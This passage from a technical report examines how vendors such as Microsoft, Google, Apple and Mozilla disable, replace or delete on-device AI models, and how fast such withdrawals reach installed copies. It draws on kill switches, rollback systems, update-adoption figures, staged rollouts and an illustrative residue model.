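Microsoft also publishes a release list with the date, version and support-article number of each component update. Apple and Google publish no equally detailed record for their models. Microsoft's list shows new versions of Phi Silica on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025, or about one a month. By August 2026 it had 62 entries for Phi Silica, but there were fewer releases than entries because Microsoft published three packages on the same day in both May and June 2025. The three were probably for different makers' chips,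 since the August 2026 package is only for Intel chips. If so, Microsoft would have to prepare a package for each maker's chips to replace Phi Silica everywhere.

The list also shows that Microsoft delivers the components in different ways. In 2025, Phi Silica and the image-processing models had their own article numbers, while Image Search, Semantic Analysis and Content Extraction shared one number on each date they appeared together. In July 2026, Microsoft included such a group in an ordinary Windows preview update, along with a component called Settings Model. Microsoft can apparently release a new version of Phi Silica separately, but it has been sending these other models with Windows.

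### Which components Windows can remove

Users cannot always remove a component that can be updated separately. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* counted nine components on Microsoft's release list in August 2026, although Microsoft's consumer page named only four. Users could remove only one of the nine, Image Creation, which generates pictures from text.

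Microsoft introduced that option on 28 July 2026, in a preview update for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2. Image Creation had three entries on the release list, all from that day. Notebookcheck concluded that Microsoft had made it a separate package on the day it became removable. This inference is plausible because the dates match, but the list records only when Microsoft began to document the package. Other users of those two versions got the option in the regular update on 11 August. Version 26H1 did not get it that month.

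Notebookcheck argued, less convincingly, that the other eight stay because Microsoft does not build them as separate packages. This explanation fits Semantic Analysis and the others in the Windows update much better than it fits Phi Silica, which has had separately numbered updates since at least April 2025. Notebookcheck itself reports that Microsoft's removal logs have a special event for an AI package that is not removable, so a component can evidently have its own package and Windows will still not remove it.

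Test versions of Windows give another reason to doubt the explanation. *Uninstall AI Components on Windows 11 PC*, Brink's tutorial on a forum for Windows users, showed an uninstall button for Phi Silica in an experimental build and two release-preview builds, the last stage before general release. The user needed administrator rights and had to restart the PC. Brink described the change as undocumented, and Notebookcheck later still counted Image Creation as the only removable component. Microsoft had evidently built a way to uninstall Phi Silica by the summer of 2026, but it isn't clear whether it has reached ordinary users.

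It is also unclear whether a removed component will be reinstalled. Notebookcheck found no answer in Microsoft's documentation. The August update for Phi Silica installs automatically on Copilot+ PCs with the latest cumulative update, and Microsoft does not list an existing copy of the model among the requirements. Read literally, these requirements would allow the next monthly update to restore a model the user had just removed. Microsoft may well check for that case, but a user who wants to be sure would have to remove the component and look for it after the next update.

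A user who can't remove a component may still be able to restrict it. Windows has a privacy page that shows which apps have recently used the local text and image models and lets the user block individual apps. The Semantic Analysis component has no switch. If it developed a fault, the PC's owner could neither remove nor disable it and would have to wait for Microsoft to act.

### Packaging, dependence and Apple's adapters

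In principle, a vendor can withdraw a model without changing the rest of the system if the model is packaged separately, but not if it is built in. The examples from Apple and Microsoft suggest distinguishing replacement from removal, because a company may package a model so that it can be replaced separately without allowing anyone to remove it separately.

| Model | Replacement without a system update | Removal by the user |
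|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Yes | Yes, with a setting |
| Apple's on-device model | Not documented on released systems | Yes with the old switch; only unofficially in macOS 27 |
| Phi Silica | Yes, if Windows is up to date | Only in test builds, as far as is known |
| Image Creation in Windows | Yes, as a separate package since July 2026 | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Semantic Analysis in Windows | Updates have arrived with Windows | No |

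The principle is harder to apply to Apple's adapters for other companies' apps. They were separate from the system in almost every practical way, but a system update was enough to end their use.

In Apple's version 26 operating systems, developers could train an adapter to teach the on-device model a special task. Each adapter took up about 160 MB of storage, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. Apple recommended 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Developers had to ask Apple for permission to distribute an adapter with an app. Apple advised them to keep adapters on a server rather than inside the app, so that each phone could download the one that matched its on-device model.

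A developer could therefore withdraw an adapter without Apple's help, by removing it from the server and changing the app to stop using it. Apple could not replace the base model without affecting the adapters, because each adapter is a correction to one specific set of weights. Apple warned developers that they would have to retrain their adapters for system updates. It lists only one toolkit for all version 26 releases, although the model changed at 26.4, so it is unclear whether existing adapters still worked afterward.

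Apple stopped supporting adapters as of version 27, as it told a developer who asked in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether a toolkit for the new on-device model was coming. In its 2026 presentation of that model, Apple described it as "rebuilt from the ground up". Apple also said in the thread that it would update the toolkit's page, which now carries a notice that version 26.0.0 is the last release and is incompatible with the new systems.

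Installing version 27 replaces the base model that an adapter needs, so Apple could disable adapters without deleting them. The unusable adapter file may stay on the phone until the app removes it. Apple's programming tools included a function for removing obsolete adapters, according to the *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, but the app had to call it. The adapter can presumably keep working on a phone that stays on version 26, so the number of phones where it stops working depends on how many people update.

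Separate packaging let developers withdraw their adapters but did not protect the adapters from changes to the base model. If Apple had to replace that model for safety reasons, every app that relied on an adapter would lose its specialised version of the model at the same time, including apps that had nothing to do with the fault. Apple could avoid this by supplying a compatible toolkit in advance, but developers would need time to retrain and test their adapters, which an urgent withdrawal might not allow.

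The adapter programme also put copies of the model outside Apple's delivery service. A developer needs the base weights to train an adapter, so each version of the toolkit contained a copy that could run on a Mac with 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with a suitable graphics chip. Members of Apple's developer programme could download the toolkit after accepting the terms. Apple has since removed the first two test versions from its site, which prevents new downloads but does not delete the copies developers already have.

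## Switching a feature off without removing the model

Stopping the software from using a faulty model is often quicker than replacing the model, which requires having a better one and sending gigabytes to every device. A vendor can do this through remote configuration: the device regularly fetches a small settings file, and the software checks it before running a feature. Google's Chrome Variations and Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback are documented general-purpose systems of this kind. There seems to be no public record of either company using its system to turn off an on-device model, so how well the systems would work for that has to be inferred from their design.

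### Chrome Variations

Chrome Variations, which Google's engineers call Finch, can turn a browser feature on or off or change how it behaves. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, Chrome requests the settings file from a dedicated server every 30 minutes and each time it starts. The server sends only the changes from the previous copy, in compressed form. New settings take effect only when the user restarts Chrome, so a browser left open for a week may keep running a feature after it has received the settings that turn it off.

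Chrome checks Google's signature on the file and works out on the computer which settings apply. The startup code in Chromium (2012) uses the browser's version, the country and the type of processor, among other things. (The years given for Chromium's files are when developers started them, and the code has changed since.) Google could therefore limit an order to one version of Chrome in one country, which might be useful if a single regulator objected to a model.

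Google says it rarely uses Variations to turn features off. It gives the example of a new networking feature that attackers have found a way to overload. But Google can only switch off what its developers have connected to a flag, a named on/off setting in the code. Chromium's guidelines require a flag for almost every new feature, but they tell developers to remove new flags one or two major versions after launch. Once a flag is removed, Google would have to update the browser to turn the feature off. This is a problem for AI features, because people may discover a model's faults long after it comes out.

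The guidelines also exempt features that arrive through the component updater, as Gemini Nano does, because Google can replace a bad component with a fixed one. This reasoning is weaker for a model than for most components, since a fix might require more training, and then every computer would have to download another 4 GB.

The on-device model has some flags of its own. One of those listed in Chromium (2024) controls whether the model can run on the computer's main processor. Google could presumably turn that flag off to stop the model from running on computers that lack a suitable graphics chip.

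### Known Issue Rollback

Microsoft's system can undo one change in a Windows update without removing the rest. Microsoft keeps the old code beside the new code, and a setting on the device determines which runs. If the new code causes trouble, Microsoft sends a configuration change that switches Windows back to the old code. Consumer devices get the configuration change through Windows Update within 24 hours and may need to restart. Devices that don't connect to Windows Update never get it.

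Most of the code changes in Microsoft's monthly updates support rollback, but security fixes do not. If a security fix to an AI feature made the feature misbehave, Microsoft could not use this system to undo the fix.

Known Issue Rollback can only return Windows to earlier behavior. It might make an AI feature disappear if a monthly update added it, but a feature that was there from the start would have no older code to return to. Microsoft describes a choice between two pieces of code, not two sets of weights. To return to last month's Phi Silica, Windows would need to have kept last month's weights, and Microsoft does not say that it does.

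Microsoft collects data on whether rollbacks have taken effect, so it can estimate how many devices have applied one. Chrome users can find a list of active settings on an internal page, but the list is encoded, and Google recommends sending it to a Chrome engineer to decode.

### Firefox's settings for AI models

According to Mozilla's *Models management*, the Firefox browser checks a remote settings service to find which AI model to use for each task. When Mozilla changes the version listed there, Firefox downloads the new model, with no change to the browser's code. Remote configuration can therefore trigger a model's replacement as well as turn a feature off.

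Firefox also has a list of allowed and denied model sources. Mozilla developer tarek proposed it in *models and organizations allow/deny lists* to handle anything from a single "rogue model" to a whole organisation. Firefox checks each model file's web address against the list, and the address must match an allowed entry and no denied one. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Runtime* still includes the list among the browser's live settings.

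In tarek's design, Firefox makes this check when it downloads a file. An entry denying a rogue model would keep it from reaching more computers, but might not stop the copies Firefox had already stored. Mozilla does not seem to have documented any use of the list against a model.

### Kill switches and server-enabled features

Some devices never accept remote settings, so a feature's default state matters. If the feature is on by default, the vendor needs a kill switch, a remote setting that turns it off. A server-enabled feature is off by default and runs only on devices that have received a setting to turn it on.

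Google's *What is a Chrome Finch experiment?* (2025) argues that server-enabling a feature is safer than relying on a kill switch. Some browsers don't accept remote configuration, for instance because an employer's policy forbids it, so they never receive the kill switch and keep running the faulty feature. If the feature is server-enabled, these browsers never start it.

Suppose a vendor installs a summarising feature on 100 devices, five of which do not accept configuration changes. If the feature is on by default, all 100 devices run it. When the vendor uses the kill switch, 95 stop and five keep running it. If the feature is server-enabled, the setting that turns it on reaches only 95 devices, and all 95 stop when the vendor changes the setting to "off". However, the owners of the other five devices never get the feature, even if nothing goes wrong with it.

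A feature enabled from the server can keep running on a device that later goes offline, because Chrome stores the "on" setting and loads it again each time it starts. Google's conclusion that server-enabling lets it "guarantee the ability to disable it for absolutely all users" is therefore too strong.

In Chromium (2022), stored settings expire when they are more than 30 days old, but only if the browser was built after it fetched them. An offline browser normally gets no new version, so its settings stay valid indefinitely. A Chromium test confirms that this is intentional, because it requires a browser built 32 days ago to keep settings it fetched 31 days ago.

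An end date wouldn't help on an offline computer either. Google says that each set of variations has a fixed duration, but the code in Chromium (2014) checks for expiry using the date of the settings or the date of the browser's build, whichever is later, rather than the device's clock. Neither date changes while the computer is offline, so the variations don't expire.

The table adds this case to the example. The offline device is one of the 95 that accept configuration.

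| Devices running the feature | Kill switch | Server-enabled feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vendor turns it off | 100 | 95 |
| Afterwards, if all the others are online | 5 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if one device has gone offline | 6 | 1 |

Server-enabling still leaves five fewer devices running the feature, but it doesn't turn the feature off on the device that lost its connection. This hardly matters for most browser features, because an offline browser has few web pages to load. It matters more for an on-device model, which can keep summarising and rewriting text without a connection. A permission to run that expired by the device's own clock would solve this, but it would also turn the feature off for people who were offline for ordinary reasons.

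The expiry rule can undo a kill switch. Suppose a computer receives the order to turn a feature off, and its network then blocks Google's settings server but still lets Chrome update. Once the stored settings are more than 30 days old, Chrome ignores them and goes back to the defaults in the installed version. If the feature is on by default, it starts running again. A feature that is off by default but had been turned on by the server would turn off. Google could keep the disabled feature off by also changing its default in the next version of Chrome.

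Repeated crashes could also bring back a withdrawn feature without the user doing anything. Chrome responds to them by trying an earlier set of settings that worked, which may date from before the order to withdraw the feature. If it keeps crashing, it ignores remote settings altogether.

Server-enabling is also usually temporary. Once Google is satisfied that a feature is safe, it turns the feature on in the browser's code. After that, Google can switch the feature off remotely only if it has a kill switch. Functions that websites can call, such as the Prompt API, may never have been server-enabled. Chromium's guidelines discourage gradual remote rollouts for these functions, because a website is harder to fix if it breaks for only some of its visitors. The guidelines recommend turning the functions on for everyone and keeping a kill switch.

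### What stays on the device

Chrome has an internal page where users can set many of its flags, including one for the on-device model. BGR's *Google Chrome Just Silently Installed A 4GB AI Model On Your Device* advised readers to turn that flag off, restart the browser and then delete the weights. Android Authority gave the same advice to people who didn't yet have the "On-device AI" setting. Turning the flag off stops the download but leaves about 4 GB of weights on the disk. If Google turned off the same flag remotely, the weights would probably stay there too.

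After a feature is switched off, other programs or browser features may still be able to use the model's weights. The user may also be able to turn the feature back on. Google says that most features it controls through Variations have an entry on the flags page, where the user could probably do this.

Developers can also write a switch that deletes something a feature depends on. Chrome's Read Aloud feature depends on a browser extension, a small add-on program. Chromium's *[Read aloud] Uninstall the extension if the flag turns off* made Chrome remove the extension when the feature's flag goes off, as a failsafe in case the developers had to turn off the feature after launch. They could presumably do the same for a model, but they would have to add the code before they needed it.

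Google can already delete Chrome's smaller models by leaving them out of a server reply. The browser periodically sends Google a list of the task models it uses, and the server replies with the current versions. If the reply omits a model that was on the list, the code in Chromium (2019) removes that model from the browser's store and notifies the features that were using it. If the browser gets no reply, it keeps the model. This code is better evidence of remote deletion than anything Google has published about Gemini Nano, whose main weights are delivered differently.

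### Disablement compared with deletion

The table compares the two acts for a large model, with Gemini Nano in Chrome as the example.

| | Disablement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A running browser fetches the setting within about 30 minutes, but has to restart to apply it. | Chrome can delete the model while it is in use, but some triggers take 30 days. |
| Reversibility | The vendor changes the setting back. | The device has to download the model again. |
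| Data volume | A small change to a settings file. | Almost nothing to delete the model, but about 4 GB per computer to restore it. |
| Certainty | The weights remain, and crashes, expired settings or the user may turn the feature back on. | The weights are gone from the device, unless something triggers a new download. |

Deleting the model can be quicker than switching the feature off, because Chrome can delete it without a restart. But if a remote setting triggers the deletion, Chrome has to restart first.

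The bigger difference is that disabling a model is easier to reverse if the vendor has made a mistake. Suppose Google deleted the model from a million computers and then found the alarm was false. It would have to send out about 4 petabytes to restore it, and some computers might not qualify for the download. A laptop with 10 GB free would have about 14 GB after the deletion, still less than the roughly 20 GB Chrome requires for a first installation. If Google had only disabled the model, all of these computers could use it again after fetching a setting and restarting.

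Li (2026), in *The LLM has suddenly become unavailable (Version 148.0.7778.168 (Official Build) (arm64))*, reported that the model had vanished from Chrome during a development session in May 2026, though it still worked in Canary. Three days later Li found that the "On-device AI" setting was off, and did not remember changing it. Turning it on and calling the AI function started a new download. Thomas Steiner of Google suggested that the setting might have had the wrong state when Google rolled it out. That would mean a wrong default had deleted a working model, but nobody in the thread confirmed his explanation.

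Whether to disable the feature or delete the model depends on what is wrong with the model. If its summaries are unreliable, disabling the feature is probably enough, since few people would bother to run the model another way. If someone could misuse the weights themselves, disabling the feature does little, because the people most likely to misuse them are also the most likely to load them in another program.

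A vendor that isn't sure whether to delete a model can disable it at once and decide after investigating. But turning off the wrong setting can block a later deletion. Chrome queries Google's server about its smaller models only while a flag for model downloads is on. If Google turned off that flag to stop a bad model from spreading, Chrome would also stop querying the server and would never receive the instruction to delete the copies it already has.

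## How fast a withdrawal reaches installed copies

A vendor can send out a withdrawal as a configuration change, a new model file, a new browser version or a new operating system version, and each spreads at a different speed. Measured speeds range from 145 million computers in 20 hours to 1% of Android devices in four months, but the measurements cover very different populations and hardly any concern AI models.

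### Configuration changes

The best public figures come from Known Issue Rollback, the Microsoft system that switches Windows back to older code. *Known Issue Rollback* (Vernon and Madhavan, 2021) describes its use in April 2020, when a preview update for Windows 10 version 1903 stopped some games from running. Microsoft started sending the rollback by 10 p.m. on 29 April and had configured 145 million devices after 20 hours and 236 million after 72 hours.

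Microsoft does not say how many devices had version 1903, but there must have been at least 236 million, so the order had reached at most 61% of them after 20 hours. The pace fell from an average of about 7 million devices an hour in those first 20 hours to under 2 million an hour after that. One would expect this slowdown if computers in daily use respond first and the others respond when somebody next turns them on.

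The figures probably overstate how well the system would withdraw a model. A rollback takes effect only when the device restarts, so some of the 145 million devices may still have been using the new code. Only about 170,000 devices had installed the faulty update when Microsoft found the cause, so nearly all the others received the order before the fault reached them. If the fault were in a model that the vendor had shipped months earlier, every device would be running it at least until the order arrived.

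Microsoft also took about two days after the first signs of trouble to order the rollback. Its staff noticed around a dozen complaints on social media on 27 April, traced the fault to a particular code change by 29 April, and decided on the rollback that evening. Slightly worse advice from a model on some subjects could go unnoticed for much longer than an obvious fault like a game that won't start. The speed of the order would then make little difference to the total time people spent using the model.

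Google does not seem to have published similar figures for Chrome, where the delay depends mostly on how often people restart their browsers.

### Model downloads

No one seems to have published measurements of how fast a new version of Gemini Nano, Phi Silica or Apple's model spreads. A single computer with a good connection could have a replacement within half an hour of someone opening the browser, given that the component updater initially waits six minutes and the download took 15 minutes on Hanff's Mac.

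Many computers will take longer because they are not online for long enough. According to Tom's Guide's *Windows updates need up to 8 hours to reliably install, says Microsoft*, a Windows PC needs at least two continuous hours online, and six hours in total, after an update comes out. The figures come from Guyer (2022), in *Achieve better patch compliance with Update Connectivity data*. A laptop that someone uses for 90 minutes every evening would reach six hours in four days, but never two hours in a row. Half of the Windows 10 devices on versions that Microsoft no longer serviced did not meet the minimum.

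Guyer's figures are for Windows updates in general. Phi Silica's packages may need less time, unless the PC first has to install missing Windows updates.

Apple also requires an iPhone to have at least 30% battery to install an automatic update, and a Mac with an Apple chip to have at least 50%. The device must be plugged in to download and prepare the update. For the small patches called Background Security Improvements, the battery requirements fall to 20% for an iPhone and 10% for a Mac. A phone that charges overnight will usually meet either set of conditions, but a small patch has a better chance of installing during the day.

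### Browser versions

A withdrawal that involved changing the runtime or a feature's default setting would require a new browser version. The most detailed measurement of how browser updates spread is in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). Duebendorfer and Frei used the logs of Google's web servers, to which each browser reports its version number. They counted each browser only once a day, using a cookie to identify it, and calculated what share of that day's users had the newest release.

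Twenty-one days after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version. The best results for the other browsers were 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. At the time, Chrome checked for updates every five hours, even when it was closed, and installed them without asking. Firefox asked the user to click once, and Opera required a complete reinstallation. Firefox was slightly ahead of Chrome for the first five days, perhaps because its prompt got people to restart the browser, but its share of updated users levelled off much earlier.

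The 97% is a share of people who visited Google that day with cookies enabled and already had version 1 of Chrome, so it leaves out computers that nobody was using. Chrome was less than a year old, so its users had chosen it recently. Duebendorfer also worked for Google. Still, the curves for successive Chrome releases were very similar, so the result was not limited to one release.

Duebendorfer and Frei attributed the missing 3% to several causes. Some people had not restarted the browser in three weeks. Internet cafés and test laboratories often ran Chrome from a read-only disk image, which restored the old version at every restart. Firewalls blocked some updates, and a few users had removed the updater. Most of these obstacles would also affect a silent model update.

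Phi Silica, like Safari, depends on updates to the operating system. When Apple began requiring recent system patches for new Safari versions, the share of users on the newest version after three weeks fell from 53% to 33%. A similar dependency could slow a replacement for Phi Silica, although Windows now installs most of its own updates automatically.

In September 2026, Google began releasing a major version of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four (Lilly, 2026, *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule*). Businesses can choose a channel with eight weeks between major versions. A shorter cycle gets planned changes to users sooner, but urgent fixes were never tied to the cycle, and people still have to restart the browser.

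The new schedule also makes the old method of tracking a single version's share misleading. In the 2009 logs, one Chrome release lost most of its share within a week because Google had already replaced it. With a major version every two weeks, most versions will never reach a 97% share. To measure how far a withdrawal has spread, one would have to count the copies running the corrected version or any later one.

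Other programs have done much worse than Chrome. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa et al., 2015), a peer-reviewed study, tracked patches for 1,593 security flaws in ten popular programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. When attackers' code for a flaw appeared, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch. Programs that updated automatically did better. Some computers had more than one copy of the same program, and patching one copy left the other vulnerable. A computer with two browsers that each store their own model could have the same problem.

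### Operating-system versions

Operating systems have the most public figures on update adoption, but these figures are the hardest to apply to AI models. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) report Apple's own numbers. Vaculík's *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (2026) gives the latest figure for iOS 27, using data from the analytics company TelemetryDeck. Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026) reports Android figures from Google's tool for developers. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) covers Windows.

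| Version | Time since release | Share | Devices counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26 | 150 days | 66% | iPhones that used the App Store on 12 February 2026 |
| iOS 26 | 265 days | 79% | iPhones that used the App Store on 7 June 2026 |
| iOS 27 | 80 days | 60.7% | Devices in TelemetryDeck's data, including iPads |
| Android 17 | About 4 months | 1% | Devices that contacted the Play Store within seven days |
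| Windows 11 | 5 years | Over 70% | Windows PCs |

None of these populations is limited to devices with an on-device model. Apple's figures include old iPhones that cannot run Apple Intelligence, and some that cannot install iOS 26. iPhones introduced in the previous four years are a closer match, and Apple's figures for them were 74% in February and 86% in June. All of Apple's figures leave out phones that did not use the App Store on the day of measurement, including phones that were switched off.

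Outside estimates of update adoption can be badly wrong. In January 2026 the analytics firm StatCounter put iOS 26's share at about 15%, according to Neowin's *Latest iOS 26 market share comes as a big surprise for Apple* (2026). Pixel Envy's *Two Small iOS 26 Usage Share Updates* reported that StatCounter's chief executive later confirmed the company had counted iOS 26 users as iOS 18 users. On the first full day of corrected data, the two main releases of iOS 26 had a combined share of 49%.

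StatCounter put Windows 11 at 68.93% of Windows desktops in July 2026, down almost a percentage point from June, according to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026). That many people are unlikely to have gone back to an older Windows in a month, so a change of that size is probably noise.

Samples of enthusiasts can overstate how far an update has spread. After the report that Android 17 was on 1% of devices, Android Authority polled its readers, and 58.2% said they had it (Walker, 2026, *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17*). A vendor might similarly overestimate how many devices a withdrawal has reached if it judged by the people who write to it about AI features.

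### Why upgrade figures understate the speed of model updates

People often have to choose a major upgrade, and the vendor may not be encouraging them to. Apple listed iOS 26 as an optional extra at the bottom of the update screen until 2 December 2025, 78 days after its release, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pushes iPhone Users Still on iOS 18 to Upgrade* (2025). It made iOS 27 the main offer after 24 days. iOS 27's share was 36.38% at the end of October 2026, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), and it rose by more than 24 points over the next month or so. Part of the difference in adoption between the two versions therefore reflects Apple's decisions rather than limits on how fast phones can update.

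Some iPhone owners avoided iOS 26 because they disliked its redesign. A new model file doesn't change how the phone looks, and the owner may never notice it. The vendor also has less reason to ask permission, since the owner doesn't have to learn anything new.

Phones that stay on an older system can still receive updates to it. In late October 2026 Apple released security fixes for iOS 26 and iOS 18 along with a new version of iOS 27. It could presumably include a corrected model in an update to iOS 26, so an iPhone that had not moved to iOS 27 would not necessarily keep the old model.

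On Android, the system version has even less to do with the model, because Google replaces Gemini Nano through AICore. The 43.6% of devices on Android 13 or older can't have the model, so they don't affect the reach of a withdrawal. Android 17's 1% share of devices would matter only if the withdrawal required a change to Android itself.

The Windows 11 figure is no more relevant to Phi Silica, because Copilot+ PCs are sold with Windows 11 already installed. Microsoft has also been moving compatible consumer PCs to Windows 11 version 25H2 automatically, according to Clubic's *Windows 11 25H2 s'impose peu à peu* (2026), so even the larger updates no longer depend entirely on the owner's choice.

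Background model updates should therefore reach devices faster than major upgrades, but it is hard to know by how much. The difference is least certain for Apple, because it documents changes to its model only in system updates. An estimate would need the speed of small updates such as 26.4, but Vaculík's figures, like most of Apple's, cover only major versions.

### Estimating the residue

Devices differ so much that an average delay is not very useful. A better estimate divides the installed copies into groups that respond at different speeds and adds up what is left in each:

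R(t) = N × [w₁u₁(t) + w₂u₂(t) + … + wₖuₖ(t)]

Here R(t) is the residue after t days, N is the number of installed copies, and wᵢ is the share of copies in group i. The shares add up to 1. The last term, uᵢ(t), is the fraction of that group on which the withdrawal has not yet taken effect. A simple choice is to keep uᵢ at 1 until the withdrawal starts on day dᵢ, and then to halve it every hᵢ days:

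uᵢ(t) = 2^(−(t − dᵢ)/hᵢ) for t ≥ dᵢ

Suppose a vendor has 500 million installed copies of a model. It can immediately send an order to disable the model, or it can prepare and test a replacement and start sending it on day 5. All inputs in the next table are plausible assumptions, not measurements.

| Group | Share of copies | Halving time, disable order | Halving time, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
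| Devices in regular use | 80% | 0.5 days | 2 days |
| Devices in occasional use | 17% | 7 days | 14 days |
| Devices that never respond | 3% | None | None |

After seven days, the number of copies the disable order has not reached is 500 million × (0.80 × 2⁻¹⁴ + 0.17 × 2⁻¹ + 0.03), or about 58 million. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Time since the decision | Residue, disable order | Residue, replacement |
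|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 192 million | 500 million |
| 7 days | 58 million | 292 million |
| 30 days | 19 million | 40 million |

The Windows rollback provides a rough check on the disable order. With these inputs, the order reaches 68% as many copies in 20 hours as it does in 72. The ratio in Microsoft's figures is 61%, so the assumed start is a little too fast.

The early residue depends mainly on how fast regularly used devices respond. If their halving time for the disable order were one day instead of half a day, the residue after one day would rise from 192 million to 292 million copies. After 30 days, it would be 19 million in either case, with 15 million copies on devices that never respond and the rest on devices in occasional use. A faster server would therefore barely reduce the residue after a month. To reduce it further, a vendor would have to find a way to reach these devices.

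The 3% guess matters most in the long run, and it could easily be too low. It matches the share of Chrome users who were behind after 21 days in 2009, but that figure covers only browsers in use. A count of installed copies would include those on laptops that nobody has opened for a year. Those copies do no harm while the laptop is off, but they can run when someone opens it again.

### The amount of data

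Sending a 4 GB model to 500 million devices means transferring two exabytes of data. To finish in a week, the vendor would have to send about 26 terabits a second continuously. If an instruction to disable the model took up 10 kilobytes, a generous guess for one setting, sending it to every device would take 5 terabytes, 400,000 times less data than sending the model.

The total would be lower if many of the devices had a smaller model, such as Chrome's 2.7 GB version for computers without a suitable graphics chip, but it would still be large enough to affect the schedule. In 2009 Google's update servers offered each copy of Chrome a new version only with a certain probability, partly to limit the load from downloads. If a vendor did the same with a replacement model, some devices that were ready for it would have to wait.

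### Staged rollouts

Vendors also delay updates on purpose through staged rollouts, which let them find faults before everyone has the new version. An older version of Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* lists the stages for Chrome. On Windows and Mac, Google offered a new version to 5% of users, then 15%, 50% and 100%. On Android, the rollout started at 1%. On iPhones, Google had to follow a fixed seven-day schedule of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%.

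On the iPhone schedule, half of users wait until the seventh day, and the average wait is about five days. But if Google finds a serious fault on the fourth day and stops the rollout, only 10% of users will have been offered the faulty version.

Operating system updates can take longer. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told a customer in 2022 that Apple first offered an update to people who looked for it in Settings, and began installing it automatically one to four weeks later, after receiving feedback (MacRumors, *Apple's Craig Federighi Explains Why iOS Auto-Updates Often Arrive Several Weeks Late*, 2022). Microsoft began offering Windows 11 version 26H2 on 29 September 2026 (Giret, *Microsoft Starts Rolling Out Windows 11 Version 26H2*, 2026) and finished the staged rollout on 21 October (the Japanese blog ソフトアンテナ, *Windows 11 26H2が全対象ユーザーへ展開開始*). The update took 22 days to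 become available to every eligible PC, and some owners will have waited longer to install it.

The CrowdStrike fault of July 2024 is the best-known example of what can happen when an update is not released in stages. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, regularly downloads small files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent a faulty file to Windows computers worldwide, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then, Microsoft estimated, the file had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines but including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

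The repair took much longer because Falcon loads early when Windows starts. An affected computer crashed, restarted and crashed again, usually before it could download the corrected file. Someone generally had to start each computer in a repair mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they might also have to find and type in a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July, six days later, and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the affected ones presumably recovered more slowly.

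If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' computers first and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised to release such files in stages.

A faulty AI model is less likely to do this much damage. It would normally crash a browser tab or an app, and the device could still download a correction. A bad update to the software around the model, such as the code for a particular chip, is more dangerous, as is a mistaken command that breaks the channel for later commands. Either could cut the vendor off from the devices it was trying to fix.

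Whether to stage an urgent replacement depends on how harmful the old model is and how likely the new one is to fail. Let H be the harm from leaving the old model on a device for one day, B the harm from a bad replacement on one device, and p the chance that the replacement is bad. If staging delays the average device by D days and lets the vendor stop a bad replacement after it has reached a fraction f of devices, staging is worthwhile roughly when

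p × B × (1 − f) > D × H

With the iPhone schedule, D is about 5.1 days, and f is 10% if the vendor finds the fault on day 4. If the chance of a bad replacement is 2%, staging is worthwhile only if a bad replacement does at least as much harm as about 280 days with the old model. That could well be true if the old model writes poor summaries and the new one might stop phones from starting. It is less likely if criminals are using a flaw in the old model to steal money. But a vendor in a hurry may test less, and if that raises the chance of a bad replacement to 20%, the threshold falls to about 28 days.

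The vendor may be able to avoid some of this trade-off by disabling the old model at once and sending the replacement in stages. In the example with 500 million copies, about 58 million devices would still be running the old model after a week, compared with 292 million if the vendor sent only the replacement. The other devices would have no working model until the replacement arrived, and the order to disable the model could contain a mistake. The vendor could first test that order on a small share of devices for an hour or two, which would add little delay.

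## Devices that are offline, blocked from updating or out of support

In the example with 500 million copies, 15 million were on devices that never respond to a withdrawal. Some such devices are in drawers, and others belong to people who have turned updates off. The vendor can't contact any of them first. Apple tells network administrators that its devices start every connection to its update servers, so a withdrawal order has to wait until a device checks for it.

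The table groups these devices by cause and shows what each cause blocks. Most of the durations are estimates because nobody seems to have measured them.

| Cause | Remote configuration | Model files | System updates | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off or stored | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Until someone turns it on |
| Rarely connected | Delayed | Delayed for longer | Delayed for longer | Days to months |
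| Isolated on purpose | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Often the life of the device |
| Metered connection | Usually gets through | Blocked in Chrome | Often delayed | Until the device joins another network |
| Filtered network | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | Depends on the filter | Until the device leaves the network |
| Short of disk space | Gets through | Sometimes blocked | Blocked | Until someone frees up space |
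| Updates turned off | Usually gets through, perhaps not on Windows | Varies by platform | Blocked | Up to 35 days at a time on Windows, indefinitely on an iPhone |
| Past the end of support | May get through | Varies by product | Blocked | Permanent, unless the owner upgrades |

### Devices that are off or offline

When someone turns on a laptop that has been in a drawer, the old model may still be usable for about the first half hour, even with a good connection, while Chrome waits to check for updates and then downloads the new file.

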